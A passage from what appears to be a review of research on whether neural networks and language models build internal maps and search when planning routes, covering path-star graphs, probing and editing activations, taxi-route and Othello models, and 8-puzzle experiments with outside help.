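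A causal intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers zeroed the activations for all earlier direction words at the input to one layer, then ran the rest of the network. A network that has already worked out where the cells lie should no longer need those words. The random-walk model had to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east, and name the cell it had returned to. On loops of four to 12 moves, it scored near zero when the activations were zeroed in the early layers and 100% when they were zeroed at layer 8 or later. The other two models recovered only gradually and depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models kept recalculating positions from the moves and never formed a complete map.

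Even the random-walk model had a shortcut. After two or three steps it tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal, and its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, when the tendency to reverse had almost disappeared. The network apparently used the shortcut when it had seen little of the grid and a map when it had seen more.

The models are harder to compare than these results suggest. During a random walk on a 5×5 grid, more than 80% of randomly chosen directions would be legal, although the model also had to name the next cell. Writing a whole shortest path is much harder. The random-walk model was also never given a goal, so its good map is not evidence that it could plan.

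The models also differed in several ways. The shortest-path model was trained with a goal, on less varied walks that were all the same length, and with no training signal for predicting the walk. It may have scored 0% at other lengths simply because its training didn't include them. The mixed model helps separate these causes. More varied walks removed much of the brittleness but did not end the reliance on direction words, which must have come from something else in the training.

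### The path-star problem

A shortcut can also stop a model from learning the very task it is training on. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple route-finding problem to show this. Several arms lead out from a central start and never meet. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the answer is the list of places from the start to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

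```
          8 -- 2 -- 7   (goal)
         /
start   4 -- 5 -- 10 -- 6
         \
          9 -- 1 -- 3
```

Instead of this drawing, the model gets the connections in random order (for example 2–7, 4–9, 5–10, 4–8, 1–3, 10–6, 4–5, 9–1, 8–2), together with the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only one connection leads into each place: 7 comes from 2, 2 from 8, and 8 from 4.

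Language models normally learn to predict each token from the correct text before it, a method called teacher-forcing. When the model has to predict the 2, the previous number, 8, is already given, so the model only has to find the connection that starts with 8. It can predict the 7 the same way, and neither step requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

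The cheat does not work for the first step, because three connections start with 4. The model has to learn that step from a single number in each example, since it no longer learns anything from the later numbers about how the goal relates to the start. If the solution chains *l* operations and the network could use any of |C| operations at each point, it has to find one combination among |C|^*l*. With ten possible operations and a chain of five, that is one in 100,000. Training works by small improvements, but there are almost none to find here, because getting four of the five operations right leaves the answer as wrong as before.

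Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different type of network. Even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly, the models were guessing on new graphs, choosing the correct arm only about one time in *d*, where *d* is the number of arms. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

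Such a model has learned to use connections only one at a time. It does not represent which places lie on the same arm, so a search would have little information to use. Its routes make it seem to have a map and lack search, because every move follows a real connection and only the choice of arm is a guess.

The networks could solve the problem. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch learned to do so. Hiding the correct path during training, which makes the shortcut impossible, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

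Frydenlund's experiments suggest a narrower conclusion about next-token training. They reproduced the failure, but models learned the task every time on graphs with up to five arms if the connections within each arm stayed in order and the question came before the graph. In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund kept the connections shuffled and still made the problem learnable by mixing graphs of different sizes, or by sometimes asking for a place partway along an arm. These changes give the model easier versions of the same problem, in which it needs to chain only one or two lookups. None of the methods scaled well to larger graphs.

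In one of the failed methods, Frydenlund had models match the first place on each arm with the last before answering. Once the model has the first place, it only has to follow the arm, with no choice to make. Yet only four of 80 training runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the graph rather than planning, which is closer to a missing world model than to missing search.

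### Training that looks further ahead

If predicting one step at a time encourages shortcuts, training a network to predict several steps should reduce them. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*. Their method hides a random share of the text, from almost none to almost all, and trains the network to fill in the gaps. The network must therefore predict cells several steps ahead or behind, although it still writes its final route one token at a time.

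The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved by networks with 8 million parameters, each trained on 100,000 mazes.

| Training method | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100 | 45.2 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Multi-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

Each of these mazes had only one route that did not double back, so requiring an exact match was fair. The failed routes of the next-token network often doubled back, went through walls or ended in the wrong place. Other researchers attribute such errors to a missing map or a missing search, but here a change in training removed nearly all of them. The two networks also differed in design, but Nolte and colleagues had given next-token training the design that suited it better.

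In published results on another set of 30×30 mazes, a next-token network with 175 million parameters solved 19.3% of the mazes when it learned from routes alone, and 70.2% when its training text also included records of a standard search program at work. The multi-step network, about a twentieth of the size, solved 85.5% without seeing any search records. Training on written-out searches clearly helped, but a network could also learn to produce good routes without writing out a search.

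Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages them to keep a compact summary of their history. These networks solved close to 100% of path-star problems, including graphs with seven arms. With random detours, 95% of their routes through Manhattan stayed on real streets, compared with 85% for ordinary next-token training.

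### Knowing the distance instead of searching

A network could also manage without search if its representation of the space already contained the result of one. Let *d*(*s*) be the number of moves in the shortest route from cell *s* to the goal. For every cell except the goal,

d(s) = 1 + min d(s′), over the neighbours s′ of s.

So at least one neighbour is always exactly one move closer to the goal. An agent that greedily steps to such a neighbour each time will reach the goal in *d*(*s*) moves, the fewest possible.

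The next table shows these distances for the grid used earlier to explain L-shaped corridors, with the same letters and an obstacle in the uncertain cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | O | O | O | O | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 (A) | 10 | O | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | O | O | O | O | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (G) |

The agent can go left to a cell marked 8 or right to a cell marked 10. It goes left, away from the goal, and follows the falling numbers around the obstacles. If it chose in the same way but used less accurate distances, counting only rows and columns and ignoring the obstacles, the right cell would seem to be four moves from the goal and the left cell six. The agent would then keep going back into the dead end on the right.

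The distances don't have to be exact either. On a grid with four directions, every move changes the true distance by exactly one, so the neighbours of a cell at distance 9 are at either 8 or 10. If every estimate is wrong by less than one, a good move will always rank above a bad one. A network with a rough sense of distance could therefore plan perfectly in open areas and fail where walls make its estimates much worse.

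Search is still needed to work out the distances, for example a breadth-first search outwards from the goal. Storing the distances saves computation later but takes more memory. A grid of *n* cells has at most about 2*n* connections between neighbours, while a table of distances between every pair of cells has *n*² entries.

Stored distances are also harder to update than a map. If the obstacle in row 4, column 4 disappeared, only one cell of a map would need to change. But the agent's distance would fall from 9 to 5, two other cells' distances would change, and the best first move would switch from left to right. An agent relying on the old distances would fail a shortcut test like those in CogEval, even though its information about the old layout was accurate. The distances to one goal are also not a world model as defined here. Three different cells in the table have the number 8, so it's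 impossible to tell from the numbers alone where a series of moves leads.

Networks do learn representations of this kind. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) changed the path-star problem so that the network had to memorise one huge graph in its weights instead of reading a new one in each prompt. They trained networks on every connection but on complete routes to only some of the arms, then tested them on the other arms. On graphs of up to 50,000 places, networks chose the first step with accuracy as high as 100%, even when they had trained on only the first step of each route.

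The explanation is in the networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each place. The first and last places on an arm had more similar embeddings than places on different arms. The network could therefore choose an arm with one comparison, finding which of the first places was most similar to the goal, instead of a chain of up to ten lookups. This grouping emerged even when the networks were trained only on single connections. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings so that no grouping could form, the networks could not learn the task. Similarly, *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that in two-layer networks that predict shortest paths, the embeddings closely matched coordinates calculated from the structure of the whole graph.

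A compass signal, which shows only the direction of the goal, is a cruder guide than distance. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a signal inside networks trained on routes through Manhattan, including the network whose outputs had implied an incoherent street map. When they changed the signal, the network turned towards the new direction. The table compares two networks of the same size.

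| Measure | Trained on near-shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections readable from activations | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets readable from activations | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Steering error of the compass | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success when forced into detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

An intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. In the detour test, they replaced the network's choice three-quarters of the time with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. The network trained on near-shortest routes tracked direction fairly well but had a very poor map. This worked well enough until something pushed it off its usual routes.

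This agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues' result on a space with thousands of intersections instead of 16 cells. A network trained only on efficient routes can predict most moves from the direction of the goal, so learning the streets that such routes avoid would improve its predictions little. But the random-walk network had a good map and a slightly better compass, so a network can learn both.

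### How far small networks stand for large ones

An obvious objection is that these networks learned a single task from scratch, while large language models learn from varied text, including directions, maps and route-finding programs, and many then train further on reasoning. Frydenlund's results give a reason to expect a difference, because the path-star problem became learnable once the training problems varied in size. Teoh and colleagues' method also made much less difference to ordinary language models. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on standard benchmarks only from 58.8 to 59.2. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they could miss an improvement in planning.

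*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. In one test, the prompt contained a chain of facts about invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly followed three links at least 94% of the time. Following links through a shuffled prompt is very close to what the small networks failed to learn on path-star graphs. When the facts were in the models' weights instead, the same models correctly followed only 37–64% of two-link chains, although they knew every fact. The small networks showed the opposite pattern, failing with graphs in the prompt and succeeding with graphs in their weights.

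The large models were still poor at looking more than one step ahead in a network of places. Detkov and colleagues gave the three models random graphs of 50 to 60 places, written as lists of connections. The models could name a neighbour of a given place 99–100% of the time, but a place exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Some large models therefore do little better on such graphs, when answering in a single pass, than a network that can only look up one connection.

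Written reasoning removes much of the difficulty. A model that can write before it answers can start from the goal, write 7, 2, 8, 4, and then reverse the list. Small networks easily learned this backwards version of the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their training text contained no such working before the first step, so their result applies mainly to single-pass answers and much less to models that reason at length.

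Further training on reasoning also tends to work differently. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for complete answers it produced itself, so the model has no correct path to copy. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training by imitation in a model that reads images. On real-world maps, reinforcement learning somewhat improved the model's results on routes of six or more steps, which were longer than those it had trained on, while imitation improved them little.

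Models can also learn inefficient ways of reasoning, though. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), small models learned to find shortest paths from examples with written working. Some examples used an efficient method that records the length of the shortest path to each point, and others used an inefficient one. The models predicted the inefficient working with more confidence, so it may have been easier to learn. A reasoning model could acquire redundant steps in the same way, by learning the working that is easiest to continue.

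Large models still use shortcuts too: Claude Opus 4.6 was trying L-shaped corridors in 2026. The small networks show how training could produce such a habit, but not that it did so in Claude. Checking a few simple corridors is also a sensible way to save effort when most of the grid is open, so a model with a good map and the ability to search might do the same.

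## Whether maps found inside models guide their moves

The four views differ on what happens inside a model while it plans, so some researchers record a network's activations as it reads a maze or a list of moves and check whether the activations contain a map. Sometimes they also alter the map to see whether the model's moves change.

In the one-row grid, energy lies at −1, +2 and +3, and a model goes right without fetching the unit at −1. If a probe can read from the activations that cell −1 holds energy, the model probably did not misread the cell. The information may still have had no effect on its route, because a model that relies on shortcuts could carry such a map without using it. If researchers then edit the activations to represent the cell as empty, and the model's predictions about plans that go left change to match, the model has a world model that it uses at least for prediction.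 We would expect this result if the model had a map but did not search.

Neither result shows that the model ever evaluated going left. To get evidence of search, researchers would have to find both routes in the activations before the model chose, make one look worse, and see the model switch to the other. If they found it, the model's bad routes would need another explanation, such as memory or an error in the map.

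### What a linear probe measures

The best-known map found in a language model is a map of the real world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the end of each name. If **a** is that list of numbers (8,192 of them in the largest model), a linear probe predicts a place's latitude *y* as a weighted sum,

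ŷ = **w** · **a**.

Training the probe means choosing the weights **w** that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖**w**‖²

over some of the places. The second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns. The researchers then tested the probe on places it had not seen. With the largest Llama-2 model, probes accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City.

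A probe can score well even if the model has no map. Suppose the model represented only which country each place was in, with a separate signal for each country. Training could set the probe's weight on each signal to that country's latitude, and the probe would then produce a fairly accurate world map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. Its error more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place.

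In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers recording which words tend to appear near each other. Averaging the embeddings of the words in each name accounted for 50–59% of the variation in coordinates. Embeddings of whole Wikipedia entries reached 79%, compared with about 90% for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same places. Llama-2's median error was also much smaller, at 758 km instead of 2,448 km. But guessing the average position of each place's country would account for 96–97% of the variation. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true latitude (0.35) and longitude (0.23).

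Most of what the probe found could therefore be knowledge of which country a place is in. Coordinates also don't specify which places connect or what a move does, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe them as ingredients of a world model, not a complete one. Their result is weak evidence about whether a model can build a map of a maze it has just read about.

### Editing the map

The board game Othello allowed a stricter test, because every move changes the board and a program can compute the resulting position exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the network's top next-move predictions were illegal.

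Linear probes for the colour of each square were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly less often than probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe could read the board if it was trained to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it to find the information in the wrong form.

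Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change the colour their probe detected on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it cut errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised moves for those boards, so it must have worked out legal moves from its internal board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the board layout.

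Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves, not to win. Its internal map of the board guides which moves it treats as legal, but the experiment did not test how a model chooses among them.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied a task closer to route planning in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). They trained two networks, each with about 19 million parameters, to write the path through small mazes given as lists of connections between cells. In each network, the first layer combined information about a connection's two cells at the semicolon that followed it in the text. The researchers found the features that represented each connection using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features. When they switched on the feature for a connection that was not in the maze, the maze-solving network could change its path as though the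 connection existed.

These edits did not always work. Switching a connection on worked more reliably than switching one off, and in one of the networks it worked only 35% of the time. That network used two features for each connection, one of them shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use its map.

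The successful edits show that the path depends on the stored connections, but not how the network uses them to produce a path. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route to the goal, and the network never had to learn to compare two complete routes.

### Two tests of a whole map

An edit to one square or passage can succeed even if the map as a whole is inconsistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests of the whole map that use only a model's outputs. They trained networks on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. One network learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third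 from random walks.

The usual check is whether the next turn is legal, and all three networks passed it nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why passing proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Similarly, two intersections may allow the same next turn and differ only in which turns are legal several moves later.

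Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. Let *q*(*h*) be the true state after a history of turns *h*, meaning the taxi's location and destination, and let *L*(*h*) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after *h*. (In practice, a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.) A model with the right map should satisfy two conditions:

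if q(h₁) = q(h₂), then L(h₁) = L(h₂);

if q(h₁) ≠ q(h₂), then L(h₁) and L(h₂) differ exactly where the true map says they should.

The *compression* test checks the first condition. Going north and then east around a block can lead to the same corner as going east and then north, so the model should accept the same onward routes after either. The *distinction* test checks the second. Its precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and its recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

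| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection read by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

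The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys, but replacing one turn in ten with another legal turn caused nearly all of its routes to fail. The random-walk network handled far more detours, though its success rate fell to 74% when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding false ones only when a route required them. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had an incoherent map rather than a correct one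 with occasional slips.

They found a similar pattern when they tested large language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted different continuations for each set.

### A taxi that loses its place

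Beckmann and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the random-walk network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. They had found that they could read nearly every intersection from the network's activations, and they tested whether the network used this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They took two intersections that were each one move from the same goal, but in different directions, and replaced the signal for one with the signal for the other. The network then made the right move for the taxi's new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without the edit.

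The network's signal for the current intersection favours legal turns independently of its compass signal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass signal, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals. Their account of how it chooses a turn includes no comparison of routes, so this network seems to be a clear case of a map without search.

The trouble arises because the network stores the signals for thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, where they overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, another intersection's can become stronger, and the network may then take a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the network's normal inputs but 5.4% of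 the test used to draw the map.

The reply also offers a different interpretation of the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection. The network located the taxi correctly after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories the same and moved the goal farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The low scores therefore came from the difficulty of the remaining journey rather than from errors in locating the taxi.

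Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. These gains show that losing track of its location causes some of the network's failures. But more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed, so it may not be the only cause.

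A smaller network trained on random walks succeeded on 77.5% of rides with detours. Its map was no better than the larger network's, but it lost track of its position about a third as often. For these two networks, tracking position mattered more than map accuracy.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a world model has to predict where a series of moves leads, the random-walk network has one that is good for short rides but unreliable for long ones. The network's main fault is in state tracking. For the shortest-path networks, Beckmann and colleagues support the original criticism, since they could reliably read only 13–17% of the intersections. Vafa and colleagues' probe had read the current location correctly over 90% of the time in the same networks. The two figures may differ because Vafa and colleagues averaged over examples, which gives busy intersections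 more weight.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether networks generalise by state. They retrained networks on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the state. One world was a row of five positions where an agent could move left, right or stay. The networks always predicted legal moves, but a transformer scored only 0.48 for giving the same answer to histories that ended in the same position, and 0.68 for separating those that ended in different positions (1 is perfect). On Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84.

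The networks tended to group states by which moves were legal. In the row of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, so a network with this tendency will often treat them alike. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, but that network could still distinguish the intersections. They argue that the grouping helps, because confusing two similar intersections will usually still lead to a legal turn. Such grouping is therefore compatible with an accurate map, but this finding doesn't show that a network would use the map when learning a new task, which is what the 2025 tests measured.

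### Giving the map to an outside planner

If a network's map is good and only search is missing, an ordinary route-finding program should be able to plan on that map. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, using an agent that walked at random through a room of 15×20 positions. Each position had one of only four colours, so the agent could not tell where it was from the colour it saw.

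An ordinary transformer learned to predict the next colour with 99% accuracy. To plan with it, the researchers generated 100 random continuations and searched for ones that seemed to end at the target. This produced a shorter route than the long one they already had in only 30% of problems, and these shorter routes were still about 17 times as long as the shortest.

They then trained a variant that had to summarise its history at each step with one of 1,000 codes. They built a map by counting which code followed which after each action, and gave the map to a standard shortest-path program.

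| Network and planner | Next colour predicted | Problems with a better route | Length compared with shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, random continuations | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| Codes, trained one step ahead, outside program | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times |
| Codes, trained three steps ahead, outside program | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times |

The two networks with codes used the same planner and predicted the next colour almost equally well, but one was nearly useless for planning. It had merged different positions whose neighbours looked alike, so its map contained shortcuts that did not exist in the room. Near-perfect prediction of the next step therefore does not guarantee a map good enough for planning. Search could not make up for the faulty map, and planning with it solved fewer problems than sampling routes at random from the ordinary transformer.

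The ordinary transformer's result is harder to interpret. Dedieu and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn an explicit world model usable for planning, but the transformer they tested had a much weaker planner than the other models. It may have represented the room well in a form that its planner could not use.

### Inside a language model on a text grid

Networks trained on one task are easier to study than general language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a general model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through text grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time.

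A small nonlinear probe, trained on activations from just before the model began to reason, correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells. A linear probe was right for only 39% on 11×11 grids. The nonlinear probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells from their true positions, even on the largest grids. Walls were harder to recover, so the map showed roughly which direction to go but often didn't show whether the way was open.

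Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of them would have been, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map. In mazes without loops, where walls matter most, only 37% would have been. Some matches must be coincidences, since in open areas two of the four directions are often equally good.

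Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. We would expect the opposite if the model relied only on the decoded map. The model could still use the grid in its prompt, so the probe had probably recovered only part of the information the model had.

Editing the model's activations did not show that the decoded map guided its moves. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where they had decoded the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. Replacing all the activations at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, so that result is weak evidence about how the model uses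 a map.

Edits have worked better on simpler spatial questions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes and interventions for "above", "below", "left" and "right" in a small Llama model. The probes were applied to sentences that stated the relation outright, so their high accuracy is unsurprising. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for spatial layouts also worked on more natural sentences in several languages, and that editing along the probes' directions changed the model's probability of answering correctly.

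These representations may not last long enough to support a route. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes accounted for at most 37–40% of the variation in spatial quantities. Edits in the middle layers shifted the models' answers, but the information faded in the last layers. The features used for one kind of spatial task also overlapped little with those used for another. The models seemed to build a partial map for each question instead of keeping one map for all.

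### Looking for plans

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to read the model's next ten moves. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time and all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. However, an agent on a grid often keeps going in one direction, so a probe could beat random guessing on five moves without finding a detailed plan.

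After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move better, at 66.5%, but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of map decoding also fell, from 75% to 60%. Written reasoning seems to leave the model focused on its next move. The probe looked only for the route the model went on to take, so it could not show whether the model had considered others.

The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from agents that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. These agents are recurrent networks, which update the same internal state repeatedly, rather than language models, and they learned the game by reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used probes to read an agent's plans square by square. In some cases they found a complete solution to the level in its activations. Other plans had the right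 overall shape but a few wrong steps, and the researchers suspect the agent was still working on them.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of such a network, summarises two further reasons to think that it plans. The plans read by the probes affect the network's behaviour, and the way they develop suggests that the network searches from both ends of the route. Its success rate also rises by 4.7% when it processes the first view of a level ten times. We would not expect extra processing to help an agent that only applied a fixed rule of thumb.

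This is evidence that a network can work out a plan before acting without writing anything down. It is weaker evidence that the network searches by comparing several routes, because an agent could also extend and repair a single plan. The finding also does not carry over directly to language models, which have to write to continue a long calculation.

### Missed goals and failed returns

The random-walk taxi network had an excellent map but often wandered past its destination, which it had learned to do from its training data. On journeys much longer than those it had trained on, it failed to arrive 19% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activations that they could adjust to make it head more directly for the goal.

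An agent can also stop too early even when its map is intact. Late in long rides, when the goal was still far away, the taxi network sometimes activated what Beckmann and colleagues call a "give-up" feature, which made it more likely to end the journey. Returning home in GRASP also requires abilities beyond knowing the layout, such as keeping count of the remaining steps, and a probe for the layout alone cannot test for them.

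Redundant steps can have a similar cause. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model could have represented the key's location accurately and still assigned the key the wrong value.

OpenAI has not released the weights of the models in the original GRASP tests, so outside researchers cannot probe them. They could instead run the experiment on an open model that passes a cell with energy without collecting it. If no probe can find the energy in the activations, the model may have misread the grid. If a probe can find it but editing it away changes neither the model's predictions nor its route, the information is probably not part of a map that the model uses. If the edit changes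 the model's predictions about other plans but not its own route, the model has a working map that it did not use to choose its route.

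## Experiments that supply a world model or a search from outside

If a planner fails because one part is missing, supplying that part should repair its plans. Experimenters can test this without looking inside the language model. An outside program can supply the world model by tracking a puzzle's true state and working out what each move does, or supply the search by generating and comparing routes while the language model predicts where they lead. Each kind of help can be present or absent, which gives four conditions. The table shows the results expected in each condition under the two main views.

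| | Without an outside search | With an outside search |
|---|---|---|
| Without an outside world model | Both views expect poor plans | Missing search: good plans. Missing world model: poor plans, perhaps worse than before |
| With an outside world model | Missing world model: good plans. Missing search: poor plans | Both views expect good plans |

In the one-row grid with energy at −1, +2 and +3, a model that misread cell −1 as empty would find the 12-action plan once a program supplied the cell's contents. A model that never compares plans would still return the nine-action route. If a program instead listed every plan and prompted each model for the energy that each plan brings home, only the model that never compares plans would improve.

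If memory and test conditions cause the failures, the effect of outside help should depend mainly on whether it includes a record of past moves or room to reason. Help that takes these away could make the plans worse. If models rely on shortcuts, a correct map alone should change little, because a rule such as heading straight for the goal doesn't use the map.

A model could also lack both parts, in which case only the bottom-right condition would help. So if supplying one part brings no improvement, the model may still have needed that part.

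### The 8-puzzle with the board supplied

The 8-puzzle is a 3×3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, all of which can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random puzzles to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini. The models had no tools and had to return a complete list of moves. A program then played the list, and the attempt failed at the first move that was illegal or repeated an earlier board.

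GPT-5-Thinking had the best first-attempt result, solving 30% of the puzzles with a prompt that included three worked examples of a search. It solved 22% with examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning and about 8% with a plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, with the plain prompt, and Llama solved none. Most of their attempts ended in an illegal move, which suggests that they had lost track of the board.

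Schepanowski and Ling then had a program track the board. In each call, the program gave the model the current board, all the legal moves and the previous move. The model chose one move, and the program made it before the next call. A model could make up to 50 moves.

No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit instead. It averaged nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle, but these reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six steps. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models cannot plan well even when tracking the board is no longer the difficulty.

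Although this looks like the result the missing-search view predicts for the bottom-left condition, the new set-up removed more than the tracking. In the first experiment, a model could work out a whole solution and write it down. Now it had to reply with one number, and the next call included neither its earlier reasoning nor a list of the boards it had visited.

A board from one of GPT-5-mini's earlier runs shows why this matters:

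```
1 2 3
4 5 _
6 7 8
```

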